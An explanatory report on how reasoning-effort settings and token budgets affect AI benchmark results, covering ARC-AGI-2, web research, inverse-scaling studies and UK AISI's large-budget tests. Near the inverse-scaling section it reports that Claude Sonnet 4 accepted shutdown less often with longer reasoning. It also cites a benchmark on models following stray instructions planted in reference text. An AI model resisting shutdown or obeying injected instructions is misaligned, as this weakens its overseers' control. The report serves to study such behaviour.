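| Max | 89.0% | 61.4% |

DeepSeek's model gained 15.4 points on ARC-AGI-2 between the lowest and highest effort levels, less than a third of GPT-5.5's 52-point gain. It gained only 5 points on ARC-AGI-1, where it already did well at low effort. How much a higher setting helps therefore depends on both the model and the test.

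ARC Prize also shows which of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks the model passed at each level. Those come to 51 at low, 65 at high and 72 at max, close to the percentages on the semi-private tasks. The model passed 40 tasks at all three levels and 37 at none, so effort could have changed the result only on the other 43.

The model solved many of those 43 tasks at one effort level but failed them at a higher one. Max effort solved 26 tasks that low effort failed, but low solved 5 that max failed. Between high and max, the model gained 16 tasks and lost 9. If the extra effort made no difference and each of those 25 changes were a coin toss, a split at least this favourable to max would happen about 11% of the time. The same calculation for low against max gives about 1 in 10,000. One run of 120 tasks therefore shows that max beats low, but leaves some doubt about whether max beats high.

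Together, the three runs solved 83 of the tasks, or 69%. This is higher than the 60% at max effort because the model had three runs at each task instead of one. Like pass@5, the combined score assumes that someone can pick out the right answer. Some of the apparent effect of effort on a single task is probably the luck of another try. On some other tests, the overall score falls as effort rises.

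### GPT-5.6 and the price of the last few points

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes in July 2026, and ARC Prize lists a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for the family. The list gives one score per release and doesn't state the effort level. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the listed score is the one at max effort. Readers can see from the list that GPT-5.6 scored 7.5 points above GPT-5.5's best result, but not that GPT-5.5 gains 12.9 points from medium to high effort.

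Other tests suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol gains little from its top effort levels. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Agents' Last Exam benchmark by 13.1 points at its best setting and by 11.4 at medium, so raising effort above medium added 1.7 points. These are OpenAI's figures for its own model. GPT-5.5 gained 14.6 points from effort above medium on ARC-AGI-2, but the benchmarks are too different to show whether the newer model needs less effort or extra effort helps less on Agents' Last Exam.

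Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, provides an independent check with its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports these results at max effort. The costs for Terra and Luna were calculated from its rounded statements that they were about 50% and 80% cheaper than Sol.

| Model at max effort | Index score | Cost per task |
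|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | about $0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | about $0.21 |

Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) adds that for every Terra effort level, some level of Luna or Sol either scores higher at no extra cost or scores as high for less.

Luna at max scores only 51, so the alternative to Terra at max must be Sol at a level below max, where it scores at least 55 and costs at most about $0.52 per task. Raising Sol from that level to max therefore adds at most 4 points and at least doubles the cost.

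These costs can change without any change in the model's reasoning. Joos (2026) reports in *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna* that OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% by the end of July. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored one point less than Luna on the same index and still cost about 60% less per task, partly because DeepSeek discounts cached input by 98% instead of the usual 90%.

### How a model learns to follow an effort level

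In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, the effort level is set by a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's question. The line reads "Reasoning effort:" followed by low, medium or high. Adding it to just any model would not have the same effect, because a developer first has to train the model to connect the label with an amount of reasoning, as Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*.

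One way is to train on examples.

1. The developer adds an effort label to each training prompt.
2. People or another model supply a response with the amount of reasoning that suits the label.
3. The model trains on these pairs until it produces short reasoning after one label and long reasoning after another.

NVIDIA did this for the medium setting of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which it partly copied from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by using responses that model had written at its own medium setting.

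The alternative is reinforcement learning with a charge for length.

1. The developer puts an effort label in front of a problem that a program can mark.
2. The model writes an attempt, and the program checks the answer.
3. The developer subtracts a charge for every token, with a higher rate at low effort.
4. Training makes the attempts with the best net reward more likely.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used this method for its open model Inkling, whose effort setting is a number between 0 and 1. It did not publish the exact reward, but a simple version would be

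reward = correctness − λ(e) × tokens

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, e is the effort level, and λ(e) is the charge per token at that level. Suppose a 2,000-token attempt succeeds 60% of the time and a 12,000-token attempt succeeds 80% of the time. Let the charge per thousand tokens be 0.05 at low effort and 0.005 at high.

| | Average reward, short attempt | Average reward, long attempt |
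|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 |
| High effort | 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74 |

Training would favour the short attempt at low effort and the long one at high effort. The preference changes at a penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens, because the penalty for the extra 10,000 tokens then equals the 20-point gain in success. Each developer sets its own penalty, so the figure can differ between companies.

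Moonshot AI used a stricter rule for Kimi K3. On simple problems with checkable answers, a response that exceeded its token budget got a reward of −1, compared with 0 for a wrong answer. The company trained separate models for low, high and max effort in each of three areas, then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine. DeepSeek also trained separate versions of V4 and merged them. Its max mode had a longer context window and a smaller length penalty than its high mode, and added an instruction that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted."

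According to Raschka, Moonshot found with an earlier model that training with a fixed token budget can leave a model unable to benefit from more reasoning when it is allowed. Zavidnyi and colleagues saw the same thing in the model they trained with a 4,000-token cutoff. To address this, Moonshot alternated between training phases with and without a budget, which cut the number of tokens by 25 to 30% with little change in scores.

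OpenAI has not published how it trained effort levels into GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, or even gpt-oss. Raschka presumes that the GPT-5 models also receive the level through the system prompt, and suspects that OpenAI combined both training methods. Outsiders don't know how strongly OpenAI penalizes long responses in training at each level, or whether "low" means the same thing from one release to the next. The 33.0% score at low effort might reflect an unusually strong length penalty, or the puzzles might need more reasoning than most of the problems OpenAI trained on.

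### The same label at different companies

UK AISI documents how Inspect translates effort levels between companies' scales. The table shows the setting each model receives when an evaluator asks for the level in the left column.

| Requested level | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low | low | low | low | high |
| Medium | medium | medium | high | medium | high |
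| High | high | high | high | high | high |
| Xhigh | xhigh | xhigh | max | high | high |
| Max | xhigh | max | max | high | high |

Requesting xhigh for every model gives the top setting on four of these models and the second-highest on Claude Opus 5. Requesting medium gives medium on three of these models. On the Mistral model, five different effort requests produce the same run, so its scores by effort level would differ only by noise.

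The effort setting a model runs at can also depend on the software that sends the request. DeepSeek's own servers treat a request for xhigh as high, but Inspect changes xhigh to max before sending it, so two evaluators could both truthfully report "DeepSeek at xhigh" for different settings. UK AISI also notes that DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro currently runs low-effort requests at high effort, which would make low effort look better than it is.

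For older Claude models, the software has to convert the effort label into a thinking budget. Inspect sets "high" to 16,000 tokens. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, sets it to 80% of the output limit, up to a ceiling. With an output limit of 64,000 tokens, OpenRouter's budget is 51,200 tokens, more than three times Inspect's.

The "none" setting, which is meant to turn reasoning off, is just as inconsistent across models. It disables thinking on Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 always thinks, so it reasons at its default level when an evaluator selects "none". Claude Sonnet 5.5 still writes short progress notes between tool calls. GPT-6 Astra rejects the request with an error, which alerts the evaluator to the problem.

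The companies' default levels cover almost the whole scale.

| Default | Models |
|---|---|
| None | Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| Minimal | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| Low | Grok 4.3 |
| Medium | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| High | GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 |
| Max | GLM-5.3 |

At its default effort, medium, GPT-5.5 scores 14.6 points below its best on ARC-AGI-2. Defaults also change between versions. xAI set Grok 4.3 to low and Grok 4.5 to high, so comparing them at their defaults would credit the newer model with gains that came from more reasoning. Anthropic lowered the default from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so the same comparison would understate the newer model's gains.

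### How the choice of level reverses a ranking

The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are enough to support either model as the better one on ARC-AGI-2.

| Settings compared | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 at low, DeepSeek at max | 33.0% | 61.4% | DeepSeek by 28.4 |
| Both at low | 33.0% | 46.0% | DeepSeek by 13.0 |
| Both at their defaults (medium and high) | 70.4% | 56.0% | GPT-5.5 by 14.4 |
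| Both at their top level (xhigh and max) | 85.0% | 61.4% | GPT-5.5 by 23.6 |
| Both at high | 83.3% | 56.0% | GPT-5.5 by 27.3 |
| GPT-5.5 at xhigh, DeepSeek at low | 85.0% | 46.0% | GPT-5.5 by 39.0 |

The ranking of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model depends on the effort level, even when both are set to the same label. DeepSeek's model wins when both are at low, and GPT-5.5 wins easily when both are at high. Comparing one model at its lowest level with the other at its highest is clearly unfair, and a careful reader would object if the levels were given.

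DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.04 per task at max effort, about a ninth of what GPT-5.5 costs at low effort, so someone who can spend only $0.35 per task gets a much better score from DeepSeek's model. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 scores 9 points higher than V4 Flash but costs more than 20 times as much.

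## Tests on which more reasoning lowered the score

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 at every step up in effort, but scores on some other tests have fallen as effort rose. One is Deep Research Bench, which measures how well AI agents do web research. Its owner, FutureSearch, sells such agents. Each task comes with 10,000 to 100,000 stored web pages, so all the models search the same material.

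### Web research at different effort levels

*Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, FutureSearch, February 2026, updated in March) compared effort levels on more than 150 tasks that involve finding datasets, checking facts and extracting numbers. For three of the four best model families, high effort scored the same as low effort or worse.

| Model | Score at low | Score at high | Cost per task at low | Cost per task at high | Time at low | Time at high |
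|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 | $0.46 | 413 s | 375 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 | $0.55 | 159 s | 461 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 | $0.14 | 390 s | 631 s |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 | $0.39 | 526 s | 582 s |

Only Opus 4.6 scored higher at high effort, which more than doubled its cost. GPT-5 also ran at medium effort, where it scored 48.6% at $0.35 per task, between its results at low and high. Mühlbacher describes GPT-5's loss from low to high as 3 points, but his figures show 1.5.

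He argues that web research depends more on finding information than on long chains of deduction. He writes that a model with a larger reasoning budget second-guesses good early findings, follows up marginal sources and adds too many qualifications to simple answers. This is plausible, but he gives no transcripts or search counts to support it. The run times only partly fit his explanation. Gemini 3 Flash took 62% longer at high effort, but Opus 4.5 finished sooner at high effort than at low.

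FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the result. The article ends by promoting the company's product, which Mühlbacher says defaults to settings that balance accuracy, cost and speed well. According to FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy*, the product's "high" level runs Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort, and its two lower levels run Gemini 3 Flash at low or minimal effort.

The article gives no error margins. DeepSeek V4 Flash's results on ARC-AGI-2 allow a rough estimate, since 25 of its 120 public tasks changed between high and max effort. If the same share of Deep Research Bench tasks changed between two levels, and each task counted as simply right or wrong, the standard error of the difference would be

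√(0.21 / 150) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

A gap of up to about 7 points in either direction could then easily be chance. Partial credit or repeated runs would shrink that margin, but every gap in the article is 2 points or less.

FutureSearch's leaderboard of June 2026 covers 169 tasks and more models, and most of them do better at high effort.

| Model | Low | High | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 54.0% | +5.3 |
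| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.4% | 54.9% | +4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.4% | 55.3% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.5% | 47.8% | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.7% | 54.8% | +1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.3% | 50.2% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.8% | 47.9% | −1.9 |

This doesn't prove that effort helps either, because every change is within the rough 7-point margin. Eight coin tosses would also split six to two or more unevenly about 29% of the time. Opus 4.8 scored lower at medium effort (47.4%) than at either low or high effort, which looks more like noise than a steady effect.

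Some figures for the same model and setting also changed between the article and the leaderboard. Opus 4.5's score at low effort fell from 54.9% to 53.7%, and its cost rose from $0.31 to $0.43. In the article, high effort cost about 50% more than low effort and did not improve the score. By June, the leaderboard showed high effort costing 7% more and scoring 1.1 points higher. FutureSearch gives no reason for the changes.

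The evidence that high effort makes web research worse is weak. Mühlbacher's advice to start with the lowest effort level that is accurate enough still makes sense, because the extra cost of higher effort is much clearer than any change in accuracy.

### Counting two games and getting 26

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, deliberately looked for tasks on which longer reasoning does harm. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek on three kinds of task with right answers:

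- **Counting.** The question asks how many items there are, and the answer is always two. Between the items and the question, the prompt contains up to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of Python code.
- **Prediction.** The model predicts a student's grade from facts such as study hours, sleep and stress. Most of these facts have little connection with the grade.
- **Deduction.** The model solves a "zebra puzzle", in which it must work out from dozens of clues who in a row of people has which hobby, sport or drink.

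In one counting question, the model has a board game and a video game and must say how many games there are. The prompt also includes a 13% probability that the games are imported, a 61% probability that they came from particular friends, and someone's claim that the total is very unlikely to be above 38 and very likely to be divisible by 2.

With thinking off, Claude Opus 4 wrote a short explanation and answered 2. With a thinking budget of 16,384 tokens, it went wrong as follows.

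1. It noted the board game and the video game, and wrote that the answer might simply be 2.
2. It treated the exact percentages as a sign of a hidden mathematical relationship.
3. It looked for an even number below 38 that it could connect with them, and found 13 × 2 = 26.
4. It came back to the simple answer of 2, but took the word "Calculate" to mean that the problem must be harder than that.
5. It answered 26.

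The model reached the right answer twice and changed it both times. Opus 4's score on the counting questions with probabilities fell from nearly 100% with little or no reasoning to 85–90% with long reasoning. Its score fell to about 80% when the distraction was Python code.

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two main ways. In the "controlled" tests, they asked for more or less reasoning. They gave Claude and the open models a token budget and told them to use all of it, and they ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. In the "natural" tests, the prompt did not mention length. They collected five responses to each question, sorted them from shortest to longest and compared accuracy at each position.

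| Task | When the researchers asked for more reasoning | When a response was naturally longer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with probabilities | Worse for all three Claude models; flat, uneven or better for the others | Worse for seven of the nine models |
| Counting, with Python code | Worse for the Claude models and Qwen3-32B; better for OpenAI's models | Worse for Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; little change for most others |
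| Predicting grades | Worse for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1; better for Qwen3-32B | Clearly worse only for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini |
| Zebra puzzles | Generally better for the Claude models and o3-mini; mostly uneven for the others | Worse for all nine models |

The instruction to use the whole budget may have led the models to treat trivial questions as hard. The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models they didn't need to use all their tokens. The Claude models still did worse on the counting questions that included probabilities as the budget rose, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

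OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the irrelevant numbers but had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One of these gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. o3 did better on such questions when the researchers added more distractions, probably because these made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

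When Opus 4 predicted students' grades, longer reasoning made it give less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. For a student whose real grade was 7.3, the model predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. In its longest reasoning, it inferred that nine hours of daily exercise and too little sleep must have hurt the student's work. When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, more reasoning didn't make predictions worse, except in o3-mini.

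Gema and colleagues built most of these tasks to expose a weakness, and they acknowledge that the tasks are artificial. They found no such decline on GSM8K or three other sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which includes irrelevant information. Distractions from unrelated subjects, such as philosophy, lowered accuracy on the counting questions by at most 2 points. The results show that extra reasoning can lower scores, but not how often this happens on ordinary benchmarks.

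The same researchers also tested models on 15 sets of questions about AI safety, and longer reasoning made little difference on most of them. On a set about being switched off, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as its reasoning grew longer, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

### Longer responses and higher settings

Longer responses being wrong more often doesn't mean that more reasoning causes the errors. Models write longer responses to harder questions, and they get more of those questions wrong. This alone would make long responses less accurate, even if the extra reasoning helped on every question.

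| Questions | Tokens at medium effort | Correct at medium | Tokens at high effort | Correct at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2,000 | 90% | 5,000 | 92% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 30% | 25,000 | 40% |
| Average | 6,000 | 60% | 15,000 | 66% |

At either setting, the longer responses are far less accurate, but raising the effort improves the model's results on both kinds of question. The lower accuracy of longer responses in the medium runs therefore doesn't mean that the model should reason less.

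Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) found a similar pattern in real models in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*. They tested OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini on the 4,428 olympiad-level problems of the Omni-MATH benchmark, running o3-mini at medium and high effort. Within each run, they estimated how accuracy changed with each extra 1,000 reasoning tokens, after adjusting for the area of mathematics and four levels of difficulty.

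| Model | Change in accuracy per extra 1,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|
| o1-mini | −3.16 points |
| o3-mini, medium effort | −1.96 points |
| o3-mini, high effort | −0.81 points |

On the same 4,428 problems, o3-mini scored about 4 points higher at high effort than at medium effort, although it used at least twice as many reasoning tokens. With that many problems, a 4-point gain is very unlikely to be chance. If the extra tokens caused the losses described above, high effort should have lowered the score. At the rate of loss seen at medium effort, another 5,000 tokens per response would have lowered it by nearly 10 points.

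The four difficulty levels were too broad to control fully for difficulty. Two questions in the same group can differ a lot in difficulty, and a question that people find easy may be hard for a particular model. Ballon and colleagues suggest that models may reason longer on problems they can't solve, and that a longer chain of reasoning may have more chances to go wrong. Both explanations could be true, and they can't be distinguished using token counts from a single setting.

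When comparing medium and high effort, the researchers limited output to 25,000 tokens at medium and 100,000 at high, so part of the gain at high effort may come from responses that the lower limit would have cut off. Truncated responses at medium effort would also be long and wrong, which would make length look more harmful than it is.

In their natural tests, Gema and colleagues compared five responses to the same question, so differences between questions didn't affect the comparison. But this doesn't show that length caused the errors. A model that makes a mistake early may write a longer response because it keeps finding contradictions and trying to resolve them. The longest responses to the zebra puzzles contained a lot of this checking and second-guessing.

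The two methods gave different results on the zebra puzzles. All nine models did worse in their naturally longer responses, but asking for more reasoning generally helped four of them. Gema and colleagues conclude that models overthink more when they choose the length themselves. The models may also have written more because they were already struggling.

The Claude results on the counting questions are stronger evidence that more reasoning can lower accuracy. The researchers changed only how much reasoning they asked for, and accuracy fell by much more than the margin of error.

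### Few tests on newer models

No published study appears to have repeated Gema and colleagues' tests on models released in 2026. The closest follow-ups add distractions to other tasks and mainly test models from 2025.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant documents, old chats or misleading passages to 11 existing datasets. With misleading passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Accuracy also fell as responses grew longer, but they used Gema and colleagues' method of sorting responses by length, so this finding has the same weakness as the natural tests.

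*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) offers a more useful comparison because it tests models with thinking switched on and off. Its benchmark measures whether models ignore stray instructions in a reference text. Thinking consistently lowered the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3 models up to about 32 billion parameters, but it partly restored larger models' ability to ignore the instructions. These results support the claim that reasoning can make models easier to distract, though the problem may shrink in larger models.

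*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that accuracy stayed flat or fell with more reasoning on questions that depend on knowing facts. More reasoning will not supply a fact the model never learned, but it may lead the model to guess.

### Other reasons a score can fall

Even when a higher setting does lower the score, the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

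Noise could account for all the changes on Deep Research Bench. It probably doesn't explain Claude's losses on the counting questions, because each version had 2,500 questions and the researchers ran every budget three times.

Truncation can't explain an answer of 26, because the model finished its response, but it might explain some of the zebra puzzle results. Gema and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens and estimated that the largest puzzles need about 6,400 if the model makes no false starts. A solution can therefore fit within the limit, but as with the Tower of Hanoi, that doesn't show how many responses reached the limit.

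**Repetition** can also make long responses worse. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) found that accuracy first rises with the length of the reasoning, then falls as the model becomes unstable and starts to repeat itself. The repetition uses more tokens but adds little reasoning.

**Time limits** affect high-effort runs first, as ARC Prize found when o3 failed to return many of its answers. Mühlbacher reports how long the agents took but not whether they had a time or step limit.

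In long agentic tasks, more reasoning and more searches fill the context window sooner, and compaction may then drop a fact the agent found earlier. This context loss could affect web research, but not a counting question of a few sentences.

**Tools** can change the effect of reasoning effort in either direction. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested o3 on 480 simple ARC-style puzzles, presented as text or as images.

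| Puzzle format | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no tools | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Text, with Python | 67.9% | 75.6% |
| Images, no tools | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Images, with Python | 18.1% | 29.2% |

Without tools, medium effort led to about five fewer solved image puzzles, a difference that could easily be chance in a single run. With Python, it led to about 53 more. Beger and colleagues found that the models used the extra effort on these puzzles mainly to run more code, so most of that gain probably came from the tool rather than longer thought.

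Using tools more can also lower scores. Lee and colleagues found that agents with tools did better than the plain models on clean inputs but worse when the inputs contained distractions, because the agents relied too much on what the tools returned. An agent that searches more at high effort will see more misleading pages, so its score could fall even if it reasons no worse about each one.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers several kinds of agentic task. Its *HF Open Deep Research* page lists accuracy and cost for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with and without a high setting. On the same page, GPT-5 at medium effort scored 62.8% on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, at a cost of $359.83. This result was not on the Pareto frontier for accuracy and cost.

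### A test that would isolate the reasoning

To find out whether reasoning itself does harm, an evaluator would have to change the amount of reasoning and keep everything else the same.

1. Run one model on the same questions at each effort level, with the same prompt, harness and output limit.
2. Set the limit high enough that almost no response reaches it, remove any time limit, and record why each response stopped.
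3. Put all the necessary documents in the prompt and turn tools off. A second version with tools would then show how much of any change comes from searching.
4. Repeat every question many times at each level, and compare the levels question by question.
5. Stop some of the long responses at fixed points and make the model answer, as in s1's budget forcing. Count how often a right answer later becomes wrong and how often a wrong one becomes right.

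The last step compares a response with an earlier stage of the same response, so neither the question nor an unlucky start can explain a change. If more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the later reasoning would be doing harm. The test is strict because interrupting a model to get an early answer usually lowers its score.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* argues that measures of compute and uncertainty should match the way a model produces its answers. When two effort levels are compared, the error margin should therefore be for the difference between their scores on the same questions, not for each score separately.

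Detecting a small effect takes far more runs than a single pass through Deep Research Bench's roughly 150 tasks. If a fifth of the results change between effort levels, it takes about 4,100 pairs of runs, or 27 pairs per task, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss. At the prices in Mühlbacher's article, these runs would cost about $780 for Gemini 3 Flash.

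## The UK AI Security Institute's test of seven benchmarks at large token budgets

An effort level changes how much a model does before it stops on its own. An evaluator can also have the model continue past that point, with more tokens and more chances to answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, using total token budgets of 5 million to 100 million per run.

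The main experiment covered three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six ran in the same simple harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as running a command. The researchers added results from two sets of cybersecurity tasks that UK AISI had already run on a partly different group of models.

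| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Total token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Completes jobs at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes real software so that tests pass | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Answers medical questions, marked against doctors' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
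| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Breaks into practice systems to find a hidden "flag" | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Carries out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 1 | 100 million |

Within these budgets, each call had a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens. The harness compacted the history whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. The researchers never ran the tasks without compaction, so its share of the gains is unknown.

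A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each one, the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the submissions and ended the run if three or more in a row amounted to the same answer.

On the five main benchmarks, the researchers ran every task five times under each of two conditions, which makes 23,880 runs.

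- **No feedback.** The harness replies only that it has saved the answer, whether or not the answer is right.
- **Feedback.** The harness tells the model whether the answer is right, or how many points it earned on HealthBench. The run ends at the first fully correct answer.

### A curve that cannot fall

The researchers drew each scaling curve from the points at which runs first succeeded. For run i, let s be the best score of any submission and κ the number of tokens used when the run first reached that score. The run's curve is

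S(t) = 0 while t is below κ, and s from then on

where t is the number of tokens used so far. The benchmark's curve is the average over all runs.

Suppose a model tries a task five times, with a budget of 10 million tokens per run. It first submits a correct answer after 400,000 tokens in one run, after 2 million in another and after 6 million in a third. The other two runs fail. The curve rises to 20% at 400,000 tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 6 million, and stays there up to the cap.

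This curve can never go down, because McFadyen and colleagues' rule credits a right answer even if the model later submits a wrong one. When Claude Opus 4 correctly counted two games but kept reasoning and changed its answer to 26, it was marked wrong. Under this rule, it would have received credit if it had submitted 2 before 26. The curves therefore show how often a model had found a right answer by a given point, but not whether further work did harm.

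To see whether a curve is still rising at the cap, the researchers measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

If a model scores 60.0% at 5 million tokens and 61.5% at 10 million, its growth is 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers call growth below 1 point weak, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

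That threshold is very low given the number of runs. A model has 60 runs on FrontierMath under one condition, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a growth of 5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, with 500 runs each, two late successes are enough to pass the threshold. One or two runs can therefore determine whether a model's curve counts as flattened, so the pattern across models is more informative than any single curve.

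On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off by 16,000 tokens, well under 1% of the budget. On FrontierMath, the older models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later models were generally still improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, only Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

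Scores rose the longest on the cybersecurity benchmarks. All ten models that UK AISI tested on the CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. According to *More compute, more capability*, UK AISI's summary of this research, models solved about 8% of these tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. The scores of the oldest and newest of the five models tested there, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, had both levelled off by 100 million tokens, one low and the other high.

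### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at each cap with the score at the largest budget they considered typical of published evaluations. The first gain in the table is their average over the six models. They don't define the ± figures in the table, which appear to show the spread between models. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

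| Benchmark | Typical budget | Study's cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

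TerminalBench gained little in total because its usual budget was already close to the cap, but for the same multiple of compute it improved almost as much as FrontierMath. HealthBench gained a third of a point even with 625 times its usual budget.

The spreads on the top two benchmarks are nearly as large as the average gains, so some models gained a lot and others hardly anything. The FrontierMath figure comes from 12 public problems, each worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems per model. McFadyen and colleagues add that newer models' training data may have included these problems.

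The typical budgets are estimates, because published evaluations state their limits in different units. TerminalBench's leaderboard limits clock time, and SWE-Bench Pro's limits the number of turns. The researchers checked how many tokens their own runs had used when each limit would have stopped them. The estimates ranged from 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers used the top of each range as the baseline for measuring gains.

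For TerminalBench, the top of the range is a time limit of 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. Scores rise much more from a lower starting budget. UK AISI reports in its summary that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but doesn't specify whether that means percentage points. The paper's conclusion that scores on these benchmarks have little left to gain therefore applies only to evaluators who already use the most generous published limits.

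The comparison for Humanity's Last Exam has a different fault. The published limit of 64,000 tokens covers only output, while the study's curve also counts input. A model at 64,000 tokens on the curve has therefore written less than the published limit allows, which makes the gain beyond that point look larger. But the curve also counts a question as solved if any of several submissions made by then is correct, while a published run normally accepts only one submission. This makes the later gain look smaller. Nobody has measured which effect is bigger.

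Most published results can't be placed on these curves. The researchers reviewed 61 sources, including papers, model announcements and leaderboards, and found that 42 gave no token limit and 28 didn't specify how many answers a model could submit.

### Harder tasks, fewer tokens and steadier results

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, or because it solves the same tasks more often. It may also solve them with fewer tokens, which raises the score at a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured the three separately:

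- **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. Requiring two successes excludes most lucky ones.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve a task within its reach.
- **Reliability** is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks.

They fitted a regression for each measure, with the model's release date and the task's difficulty as the explanatory variables. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, calculated from the regression coefficients.

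| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | No clear change | +61 points |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | No clear change | +22 points |
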